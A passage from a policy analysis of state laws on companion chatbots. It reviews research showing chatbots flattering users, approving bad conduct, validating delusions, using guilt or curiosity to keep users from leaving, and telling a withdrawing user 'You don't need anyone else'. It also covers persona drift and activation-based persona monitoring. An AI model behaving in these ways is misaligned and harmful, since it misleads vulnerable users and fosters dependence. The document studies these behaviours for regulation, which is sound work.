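Oregon's enrolled law requires operators to post on a public website how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. California, Washington and Hawaii require similar counts. Oregon's figures cannot show the impact of the safeguards, although Lines for Life describes them as a way to measure "real-world impact." Lines for Life also says the figures will go to the Oregon Health Authority, but the law requires only the public posting.

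A count of referrals measures what the operator did, not how many users were at risk, how many contacted a crisis service or how they fared. The count can also fall when a detector improves, which makes the operator appear to be doing less to help. In the earlier illustration, the detector with 99 per cent specificity would generate about 113 referrals per 10,000 conversations. Raising its specificity to 99.9 per cent would cut that by 80 per cent, to about 23, but the detector would still find the same number of people at risk.

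Repeated referrals also inflate the figure. A chatbot that gave a referral at the start and after each of ten refusals could record eleven referrals for one person who never called anyone.

If a popular companion app reported almost no referrals, the count would give a regulator reason to investigate, especially after the results from Singapore. To learn more, the state would need to know how many users received a referral and how many followed the link. It would also need an independent check of how many at-risk conversations the detector missed. Crisis services could help by reporting, without names, how many people reached them through a chatbot.

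## Do the laws reach sycophancy?

The laws cover part of sycophancy. Adam's Law and New York's Article 48 both restrict flattery of minors, but a chatbot can agree with a falsehood, excuse cruelty or confirm a delusion without flattering anyone. Adam's Law does not restrict most of this behavior. Article 48 also prohibits "sycophancy", which could cover all of it, but does not define the word.

### How training rewards agreement

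In preference training, the developer usually uses people's ratings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two replies a rater would pick. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

If raters favour replies that match their own views, the reward model learns to score agreement highly and the chatbot learns to agree. Even a mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time when two replies are otherwise equally good. In the standard method, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so agreement adds ln(60/40), or about 0.4 points, to a reply's score.

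The developer then trains the chatbot to raise its score, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. At the optimum, the odds of agreeing are multiplied by e^(0.405/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a chatbot that had agreed half the time would agree about 58 times for every time it disagreed. Real training stops short of the optimum and also rewards accuracy, so the effect is normally weaker.

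An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), found sycophancy in five AI assistants. In the ratings it examined, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply a rater would choose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

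OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company said the model had flattered users and had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

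OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause it.

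### Four kinds of sycophancy

The word covers at least four behaviours:

- Flattery is excessive praise of users or their ideas.
- Agreement with a false claim includes dropping a correct answer because the user objects.
- Approval of bad conduct means telling users they were right to do something that most people would condemn.
- Validation of a delusion means confirming a belief that has lost touch with reality, such as that strangers are sending the user coded messages.

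A chatbot can do one of these without the others. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they think they did something wrong. A chatbot that replies "No, you did not" contradicts the user but tells them what they hoped to hear. A test that checked only for agreement would not identify this reply as sycophantic.

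### What sycophantic advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models approved of bad conduct. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong, choosing only posts where readers had blamed the writer. On average, the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. The researchers also wrote statements describing harmful acts, such as deceiving someone, and the models endorsed the act in 47 per cent of the replies that took a clear position.

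Two experiments then tested the effect on people. In the first, 804 participants read about a hypothetical conflict and a chatbot's reply to it. In the second, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned people to see sycophantic or non-sycophantic replies.

| Effect of the sycophantic version, on a seven-point scale | Hypothetical conflict | Participant's own conflict |
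|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |

The smaller effects, from people's own conflicts, are the better guide to real use. They are also relevant to existing products, because Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. However, the experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether anyone later apologised.

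The effects did not depend on a warm tone. In the first experiment, sycophancy changed people's judgement whether the replies sounded human or machine-like. This may be because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. An operator could therefore remove every compliment from its chatbot's advice without removing this harm.

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. An operator that trains its chatbot on users' ratings, or aims for frequent use, will therefore tend to reward sycophancy.

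### How often do chatbots validate delusions?

Several tests follow a delusion over many turns. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced 16 scripted conversations, each 12 turns long, in which the user's beliefs become steadily more extreme. The danger is explicit in half of the scripts and implied in the rest. The test scores whether the model confirms the delusion, assists with a harmful plan or steers the user toward help. Many of the models tested confirmed delusions.

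A conversation in *AI Psychosis* (2026) shows that a chatbot can confirm a user's belief with little praise. GPT-5 was talking to a user about Mira, an imagined figure. At turn 5, it replied that Mira felt "like someone who's been real all along". By turn 17, it was telling the user it could understand why the experience felt "deeply, unmistakably real". Almost every reply confirmed the belief, but hardly any complimented the user.

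*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic test because it uses real conversations. Its 589 excerpts come from the chat logs of 18 people who had suffered psychological harm. These logs are from the same collection as the 19 discussed earlier. Each model was given a conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. A language model then scored the reply for one of 16 behaviours. The table shows four of these behaviours.

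| Model | Affirmed the user | Attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented itself as sentient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 88.6% | 45.1% | 36.7% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8% | 22.3% | 12.3% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8% | 33.3% | 32.1% | 50.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 76.6% | 49.1% | 62.3% | 66.2% |

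How often a model affirms users poorly predicts how often it endorses delusions. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 affirmed users about equally often, but Grok endorsed delusions five times as often. Claims of grand significance correlate more closely with delusion endorsement. This suggests that a rule against praise would do more good if it targeted extravagant claims about a user's importance and left everyday encouragement alone. Five models are too few to confirm this, and the researchers used a different set of excerpts for each behaviour.

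The results also show that developers can make this behaviour better or worse. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, endorsed delusions in 18.5 per cent of replies. The rate doubled with GPT-4o and fell almost to zero with GPT-5.4. The test did not include newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

These percentages do not measure how often the behaviours occur in everyday use, because Moore and colleagues deliberately chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, and the tested model had to continue from those replies. The test could also understate the problem. GPT-4o scored much better when the researchers reran it than the original chatbots had in the logs, possibly because the test left out the real product's memory and system prompts.

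In tests of GPT-5.4, every 100 additional messages of earlier conversation raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points but had no clear effect on sycophancy. The researchers scored the two separately. Sycophancy included praise and dismissing counterevidence, while endorsing a delusion belonged to another category. A law that used this definition of sycophancy would leave out the behaviour most directly connected with delusions.

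### How a rational person can be misled

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows, in a mathematical model, that even a user who reasons perfectly can spiral into a false belief. The modeled user is an ideal Bayesian, someone who always changes their beliefs by exactly the amount that the evidence justifies.

The user begins undecided about a claim, for instance that vaccines are dangerous, which is false. Each round has four steps:

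1. The user voices an opinion, and the more strongly they believe something, the more likely they are to voice it.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing to the falsehood.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one piece at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and invents it if necessary.
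4. The user updates their belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report that supports the falsehood multiplies the user's odds of believing it by 60/40, or 1.5. Twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones raise the user's confidence from 50 per cent to over 99 per cent, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral. The user happens to lean one way and says so, the sycophantic chatbot supports that view without trying to persuade the user of anything, and the user then leans further and says so more often.

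This can happen even if the chatbot never lies. When the user states the falsehood, a truthful sycophant can support it if at least one of the two pieces of evidence points to it. The chance of that is 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for an impartial chatbot. When the user states the truth, the sycophant supports the falsehood only if both pieces point to it, which happens 16 per cent of the time.

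If p is the user's confidence in the falsehood, the chance of a misleading report is therefore 0.64p + 0.16(1 − p). This passes 50 per cent when p reaches about 71 per cent. Above that level, a chatbot that is always sycophantic will on average push the user further from the truth, even though everything it reports is accurate. Three more misleading reports than non-misleading ones at the start are enough to take an undecided user past that level.

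The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals almost never occurred with an impartial chatbot, but they occurred in half of the conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic and free to invent evidence. Sycophancy in just one reply out of ten measurably raised the risk.

Requiring the chatbot to be truthful reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, especially when it was sycophantic so often that the user noticed. But a warned user was still at increased risk when 10 to 50 per cent of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic. Combining the two protections did not eliminate the risk. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to recognise when the chatbot carefully selects truths than when it makes things up.

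The simulated user hears about the claim only from the chatbot, whereas a real person can ask a friend or look it up. The simulation therefore shows that sycophancy can be enough to cause a spiral, but not how often it does so in real life. Companion laws require notices that users are talking to AI, but not that it may be telling them what they want to hear. Even a warning about sycophancy would only partly solve the problem. A ban on flattery would make no difference in the simulation, because the chatbot never compliments the user.

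### What the two clauses cover

Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", according to GovBuddy. Article 48 prohibits features whose outputs "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user", according to the New York State Senate text. Neither clause would help most of the adults in the known delusion cases.

| Behaviour | Example | Adam's Law | Article 48 |
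|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Calling a child's ordinary poem a work of genius | Covered | Covered |
| Agreement with a false claim | Dropping a correct answer because the child objects | Not covered by the flattery clause | Covered if "sycophancy" has its technical meaning |
| Approval of bad conduct | Telling a child they were right to lie to a friend | Covered only if it encourages listed harms, such as self-harm, drug use or severe emotional harm to others | Endorsing self-harm or drug abuse covered; the rest depends on the meaning of "sycophancy" |
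| Validation of a delusion | Agreeing that classmates are sending the child coded messages | Covered only in some cases, such as a claim that the chatbot is conscious | Claims to be alive covered; the rest depends on the meaning of "sycophancy" |

The flattery clause in Adam's Law covers some delusions. If a teenager believes they have found a cure for cancer and the chatbot tells them they will transform medicine, that is disproportionate praise as well as validation. But the clause does not cover delusions of persecution, because a chatbot that agrees that a child's classmates are plotting against them makes the child more afraid without praising the child.

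The clause on harm to others covers encouragement, which makes it narrower than it may seem. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the chatbot mostly approved of something the person had already done. Telling a boy that he was right to humiliate his brother last week does not clearly encourage him to do it again, although it may make him less likely to apologise.

The risk assessment that Adam's Law requires for new or substantially modified chatbots could fill some of these gaps. It must cover severe and foreseeable psychological harm to "a reasonable child", and the operator must take measures to reduce the identified risks. An update like the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 would probably count as a substantial modification, because it materially changed how the chatbot performed.

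This duty is broad enough to include validation of delusions, but operators largely choose their own evaluations, so one that doesn't test for delusions may not identify the risk. An operator could also argue that a reasonable child would not develop a delusion, even though the children most at risk may be those with an emerging mental illness. Only public prosecutors can enforce this duty.

### Why California dropped the word

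California's legislative documents discussed sycophancy before Adam's Law passed. A 2025 Legislature analysis of AB 1064, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, called sycophancy a key concern and traced it to training that rewards pleasing the user in the short term. A State Assembly analysis from the same year called it the chief concern about companion chatbots.

In April 2026, the authors of the new bill promised measures to prevent "suicidal ideation, sycophancy, and isolation", according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*. The version that an Assembly committee considered on 1 July contained the word too. The committee's analysis shows that the bill would have required measures against "excessively sycophantic" responses and defined the term in two stages:

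- A response was sycophantic if it validated the user's "preferences or desires" and its main purpose or effect was to optimise engagement.
- It was excessively so if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The bill took this test from California's privacy law, which uses it to define manipulative interface designs.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the term was pejorative and the definition subjective, and asked for a rule against specific, identifiable conduct. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the ban was too vague to comply with. The committee's analysis suggested that the bill's author clarify the definition.

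The bill no longer contained the word "sycophancy" when the legislature passed it at the end of August. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, which announced the final vote, lists "excessive praise or flattery" among the harmful outputs and does not mention sycophancy. The announcement gives no reason for the change. The new wording describes specific conduct, as the coalition had asked, so the legislature probably made the change in response to the objections, but this is an inference from the timing.

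The change made the clause narrower but easier to enforce. A prosecutor no longer has to prove that a reply served engagement or impaired a child's autonomy, only that the praise was excessive for the context. But California also dropped wording that could have covered approval of bad conduct, since a child who has treated a friend badly usually wants to hear that they were right.

The abandoned definition might not have applied to delusions, because it covered validation of preferences and desires but did not mention beliefs. A girl who believes that her neighbours are poisoning her does not want it to be true, so an operator could have argued that agreeing with her was not sycophantic.

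### Can New York enforce its ban?

The laws should be enforceable in flagrant cases. If a chatbot regularly tells children that their ordinary homework is the work of a genius, the attorney general can call that flattery without defining sycophancy. A chatbot that agrees too readily but offers no praise is a harder case.

A court would probably start with the ordinary meaning of "sycophancy". In everyday English, a sycophant is a flatterer who seeks favour, so on that reading the word would add little to "flattery". Courts generally avoid readings that make a word redundant. AI researchers and lawmakers had also used "sycophancy" more broadly for years before New York passed its law, to include agreement with false claims and approval of bad conduct. Both points favour reading the clause in this broader sense.

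Whether New York's ban covers validating delusions is less certain. In December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 states wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to the California committee's analysis. An operator could argue from this phrase that sycophantic and delusional outputs are separate problems and that New York's legislature banned only the first. The attorney general could remove much of this doubt by defining the term in regulations, which Article 48 allows.

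Even a clear definition would leave the question of how to recognise a violation. Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum on the difficulty of deciding "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Agreement is sycophantic only if it is undeserved, so the answer depends on what the chatbot is agreeing with:

- For factual claims, a tester can ask questions with known answers, object to the correct ones and count how often the chatbot gives in.
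- For bad conduct, a tester needs a human standard. Cheng and colleagues used Reddit votes and warn that their human comparisons probably reflect American norms.
- For delusions, a tester needs people who can recognise them, and tone can mislead even careful readers. One rater in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* thought that GPT-5 was reinforcing a delusion because its language was so elaborate, then reread the replies and found that they mostly repeated themselves.

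A literal reading of Article 48 would be unworkable because every model in *DelusionEval* showed some sycophantic behaviour, which could put every operator in breach. The attorney general could instead compare chatbots and pursue those with much worse results than their competitors. A gap as large as the one between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 on the *DelusionEval* excerpts would be hard to attribute to chance. It would also suggest that the difference came from how the companies had built their chatbots, which would fit the law's focus on design features.

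A cautious operator could respond by making its chatbot colder than the law intends. A child should still hear that they did well when they have understood fractions, or that their answer is right. Another clause of Article 48 prohibits outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions". It applies to honest criticism as well as approval, so "I think you should apologise" could break the law. An operator can avoid that clause by rewording the reply as "Apologising would help", but it can reword approval too. "Your reaction makes sense" contains no praise or first-person opinion, yet it may be what a child who has hurt someone wants to hear.

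## Do the rules on emotional dependence match how dependence forms?

The rules on emotional dependence come closer to targeting a documented mechanism than any other part of the companion laws. Researchers have found that companion apps send pleas to users who try to leave, and Washington and Oregon require operators to take measures against such pleas when the user is a minor. But people in trials grew most attached to moderately warm chatbots, and most of these rules target more extreme behaviour.

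### How dependence could form

A person who depends emotionally on a chatbot feels that they need it and is distressed when they can't use it. The usual explanation has four steps:

1. The user confides in the chatbot.
2. The chatbot replies warmly and is available at any hour.
3. The user becomes attached to it.
4. The user spends less time with other people, so the chatbot becomes a larger part of their social life.

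The last step gives the user more reason to confide in the chatbot, so the process can reinforce itself. The account of Sewell Setzer in his mother's lawsuit fits this pattern, but one case isn't enough to establish which step came first.

### What the trials found

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to type, to talk to a chatbot with a neutral voice or to talk to one with an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

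People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so something else, such as the season, could explain the fall.

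In the randomised part of the study, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent, at average levels of use, than people who chose their own topics. The lower dependence counts against the idea that confiding in a chatbot creates dependence.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of warm replies. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, by adjusting its internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to acting very eager for a relationship. The warmer ones joked, simulated emotions, talked about themselves and expressed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

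Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones increased people's sadness when conversations ended by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points. Both effects were strongest at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put people off. Of the five settings, the moderate one was also closest to the typical model released in 2025.

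People enjoyed the warm versions less as the weeks passed, finding them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at parting grew over the same period. Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something and wanting it, and 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which is an early warning sign but not a diagnosis of dependence. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person developed this pattern.

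This trial also had a different result for confiding. People assigned emotional topics scored almost 9 points higher on reliance than people assigned political ones. The results may differ because the two teams measured different things. Fang and colleagues asked about distress at separation and feeling a need for the chatbot, while the reliance measure included acting on the chatbot's advice, which a person can do without being dependent.

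There is good evidence that warm replies increase attachment, but mixed evidence on whether confiding in the chatbot does. The claim that attachment reduces human contact has the weakest support. Heavier users in the ChatGPT study socialised less, but in the British trial the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on loneliness or social connection.

### Do companions relieve loneliness?

AI companions help some lonely users, at least for a while. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) cite an earlier study in which people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. It found that companions can relieve loneliness, largely because users feel heard. Fang and colleagues cite other studies that found similar short-term benefits.

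Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but the benefit shrank over the month and did not lead to better emotional health. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because they mainly compared warm chatbots with cold ones rather than with no chatbot, and they recruited a cross-section of the public rather than especially lonely people. A rule that made companions less comforting could still deprive a lonely person of something valuable.

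### What the clauses forbid

Washington has the most detailed list. The Washington State Legislature requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a chatbot to begin or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. It gives eight examples:

- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise meant to foster attachment or prolong use
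- simulated romance
- simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to stop, cut down or delete the account
- output designed to promote isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouragement to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
- statements designed to discourage breaks or suggest that the user needs to return often
- requests for gifts or purchases as a condition of keeping up the relationship

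Oregon's law covers chatbots that simulate romance or emotional dependence, reward prolonged use, or express distress when a minor wants to leave. Colorado's covers statements that simulate emotional dependence, as well as rewards. Adam's Law covers chatbots that simulate romance, claim a special relationship, encourage emotional reliance, or try to discourage breaks.

### Replies to a user who says goodbye

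The clauses on leaving have the most direct evidence. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o pose as a user, chat briefly with six companion apps and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so an operator can build a companion that doesn't pressure users to stay.

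The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. After a 15-minute chat, each participant sent a goodbye message, received one of six replies, and was then free to leave or keep chatting.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies that used this tactic | Average time people stayed | Covered by Oregon's clause on leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | Not applicable | 16 seconds | No |
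| "I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | Yes |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 34% | 43 seconds | Perhaps, as an appeal to guilt |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 20% | 55 seconds | Perhaps, as an appeal to guilt |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | Doubtful |
| Offering to say "one more thing" first | 16% | 98 seconds | Probably not |

The clause in the Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* matches the needy reply almost exactly. It covers simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment and other attempts "to arouse guilt or sympathy". But the needy reply was the least effective of the five tactics. The most effective one aroused curiosity, which the clause doesn't mention.

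Washington's law is more likely to cover the curiosity hook. A prosecutor could call the hook a statement designed to discourage breaks, or argue that the law's eight techniques are only examples because the word "including" introduces them. Adam's Law has a rule on breaks that might also apply.

The experiment shows that these replies lengthen a conversation, but not that they create dependence. Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra engagement, while enjoyment and guilt did not. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Guilt might matter more after months with a companion chatbot than after 15 minutes with an unfamiliar one, which would make the needy reply more powerful than this experiment suggests.

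### Isolation, promises and romance

The rules against promoting isolation address the final step, in which the chatbot replaces human company. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), Juneja and Lomidze simulated nine vulnerable users, including people with depression and eating disorders, and collected 1,674 exchanges with Replika in its boyfriend or girlfriend mode. A language model classified 15.2 per cent of Replika's replies as harmful. The rate was 46.9 per cent when a depressed user was withdrawing from other people. One reply in that scenario was "You don't need anyone else."

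These percentages are rough. The figure for the withdrawal scenario seems to rest on only 32 replies. The language model's labels matched human labels 86.8 per cent of the time, but labelling every reply harmless would have matched about 85 per cent of the time if harm was as rare in the hand-checked sample as in the whole set. The finding that Replika rarely resisted the user is clearer. About 91 per cent of its replies supported or mirrored what the user had said, and 1.4 per cent rejected it or set a boundary. In a repeat of the test on Character.ai, the rate of harmful replies was higher, at 35.7 per cent.

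Washington's isolation clause is meant to stop chatbots from telling a lonely teenager that they need nobody else. But the clause covers output "designed to" promote isolation, and an operator could argue that nobody designed the sentence because the model produced it. A California State Senate press release describes Adam's Law as covering manipulative outputs that "tend to foster reliance" and promote isolation. If courts read the California clause that way, a prosecutor would need to show only the output's likely effect. Washington's clause on leaving also avoids the problem, because it doesn't mention design or purpose.

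Chatbots over-promise more often than they openly try to isolate the user. *CompanionBench* (2026), by Liu, Chai and colleagues, tested 28 models in 20-turn conversations with 500 simulated users. It names five "red lines", including over-promising in ways that foster dependence, such as telling a user "I'll always be here". In the English conversations, over-promising accounted for 1,155 of 1,169 red-line events, or 98.8 per cent. The other four red lines, which include unrequested diagnoses, accounted for the remaining 14.

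The figure shows that over-promising is common compared with the other red lines, but it doesn't show that over-promising is usually serious. It amounts to about one event in every 12 conversations. In the paper's example, which is mild, a chatbot says it is happy to sit with the user in a "quiet, uncomfortable space". The language model that judged the conversations put only 538 events of any kind in the top severity tier, so it must have rated many of the over-promises as less serious than the benchmark's own classification does.

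No clause in the four laws clearly covers a chatbot's promise to always be there. The promise could count as encouraging reliance or claiming a special relationship under Adam's Law, but a chatbot can make it without calling the relationship special. New York's Article 48 is more likely to cover the promise because it prohibits outputs that imply a personal relationship.

Read literally, the rules on simulated emotional dependence in Colorado and Oregon seem to cover only a chatbot that pretends to need the user, not one that encourages the user to need it. They still address a reported cause of dependence. Fang and colleagues cite research on Replika in which users often became dependent partly because they felt that the chatbot had needs they had to meet.

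Romance is harder to assess because none of these trials isolated its effect. The main evidence is from cases such as Setzer's. Kirk and colleagues found that very intense relationship-seeking put adults off, but that is weak evidence about a teenager who has chosen a romantic character. Lawmakers have other reasons to keep chatbots from courting children, so the rule can be justified without proof that romance causes dependence.

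### Could ordinary warmth be enough?

People can probably become attached to a chatbot that doesn't manipulate them. In the British trial, sadness at parting grew in all the groups over the four weeks, including those with a cold chatbot. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. The moderately warm version increased that sadness further without pleas or threats.

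But besides being polite and kind, that version simulated emotions and talked about itself as a person would, and Adam's Law restricts claims to have emotions. The trial therefore can't show whether kindness alone would have had the same effect. Finding out would require testing a chatbot that is friendly but never pretends to have feelings or a life of its own.

The ChatGPT study suggests that making a chatbot less human-like does not always reduce dependence. At average levels of use, people who typed became slightly more dependent than people who talked to the expressive voice. The chatbot's text replies were also empathetic more often than its spoken ones. A rule that removed the voice but left the replies unchanged might do nothing to reduce dependence.

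The same doubt applies to the limits on memory in Adam's Law and Article 48. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some chatbots access to the user's earlier conversations. This made people see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend but had little effect on most measures of attachment. Users found warm versions more personalised even when the chatbot couldn't remember earlier conversations. Memory limits may protect privacy, but this trial gives little reason to expect them to prevent dependence.

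If warmth alone can create dependence, rules against manipulation will prevent only some of it. But restricting warmth would be hard to justify on the present evidence. Attachment isn't always harmful, and some people use companions because they have little other comfort. Oregon's law defines an AI companion partly by whether it remembers earlier conversations and asks unprompted questions about emotional topics (Future of Privacy Forum, *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws*, 2026), but the law doesn't forbid these features.

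### The incentive to prolong use

Operators of companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so they have a reason to keep people talking. The rules mostly regulate what the chatbot may say to keep them talking. An operator that trains its chatbot to avoid guilt and pleading can still train it to maximise the time people spend with it, and the chatbot may then learn tactics that no statute lists.

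This can happen without anyone intending it. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that ratings of short conversations overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later, so preference training favours warmth whose appeal wears off.

The rules on rewards address the business model more directly. Oregon's rule covers a system of rewards or affirmations given to a minor for the purpose of "maximizing the time" the user spends with the companion. Internal documents about engagement targets could prove that purpose. But these trials did not test rewards, so it is unclear how much dependence the rule would prevent. The daily time limit in Adam's Law caps a child's use, but the operator still gains as much from each minute below the cap.

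Article 48 also prohibits pursuing engagement in ways that override a chatbot's safeguards. This addresses the incentive to increase engagement directly, but only when engagement conflicts with a safeguard. The clause might apply if an operator weakened its crisis protocol because referrals made teenagers leave the app. It would not apply if an app kept a teenager in pleasant conversation for five hours with every safeguard working. It would also barely restrict an operator with few safeguards to override.

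The rules protect minors, but the trials studied adults, so lawmakers have had to assume that children respond similarly or more strongly. That is a reasonable precaution, but the rules leave out adults, the group for which there is experimental evidence. In the ChatGPT study, older participants were, if anything, slightly more dependent at the end than younger ones.

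## What happens when the chatbot drifts into or plays another character?

A language model can speak as many characters, and training makes one, the helpful assistant, its default. A chatbot can drift out of that character without anyone asking it to, and the user may not notice. It can also roleplay another character because the user asks or the product is built for it. In laboratory tests, models gave harmful replies more often when they were out of their default character. Washington, California and New York restrict what a chatbot may claim about being human or having feelings, but none requires an operator to check that the default character stays stable.

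### Early work on drift

The first studies of drift looked at characters assigned in the system prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Li's group attributed the drift to "attention decay", in which the model gives less weight to the system prompt as the conversation gets longer.

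*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) followed seven models through conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models played eight well-known fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000. Over the conversations, their answers came to resemble those of the same models with no assigned character, even though no conversation filled the context window. The effect was stronger when users asked for practical help than when they interviewed the character about itself.

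A chatbot playing a character can drift back to its assistant persona, which can make it safer. At the start of this experiment, models playing a character complied with more harmful requests than models without one. By the end, both refused about equally often. But the users in the experiment were not in distress, and emotional conversations can push a model away from the assistant persona.

### How to find a character inside a model

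As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to traits. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced a method for finding these directions, called "persona vectors". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, such as sycophancy. Software collects replies with and without the trait, averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other to get the vector. A developer can then monitor how strongly the trait is present, or add or subtract the vector to change the model's behaviour without retraining it.

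Lu and colleagues extended the idea from single traits to whole characters. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles and collected 1,200 replies for each role. After discarding replies in which the model had not taken on the role, they averaged the activations and calculated a direction they call the Assistant Axis:

Assistant Axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations across the other roles

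A reply's position along this direction shows how much the model is acting like an assistant while writing it. Roles such as consultant and reviewer are near the assistant end, while ghost and bard are near the other.

The researchers pushed the activations along the axis to check that it affects behaviour. When they told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that it was a language model. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant, it invented a birthplace in São Paulo. A stronger push often made the models' responses mystical and theatrical. A model that has moved away from the assistant may therefore be more likely to claim to be human, which several statutes forbid.

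### Which conversations cause drift?

The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models being tested stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user worked through emotional problems or discussed whether AI is self-aware.

A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, whose content explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell. It explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The gradual drift in these conversations may therefore come largely from changes in the user's messages as the conversation develops.

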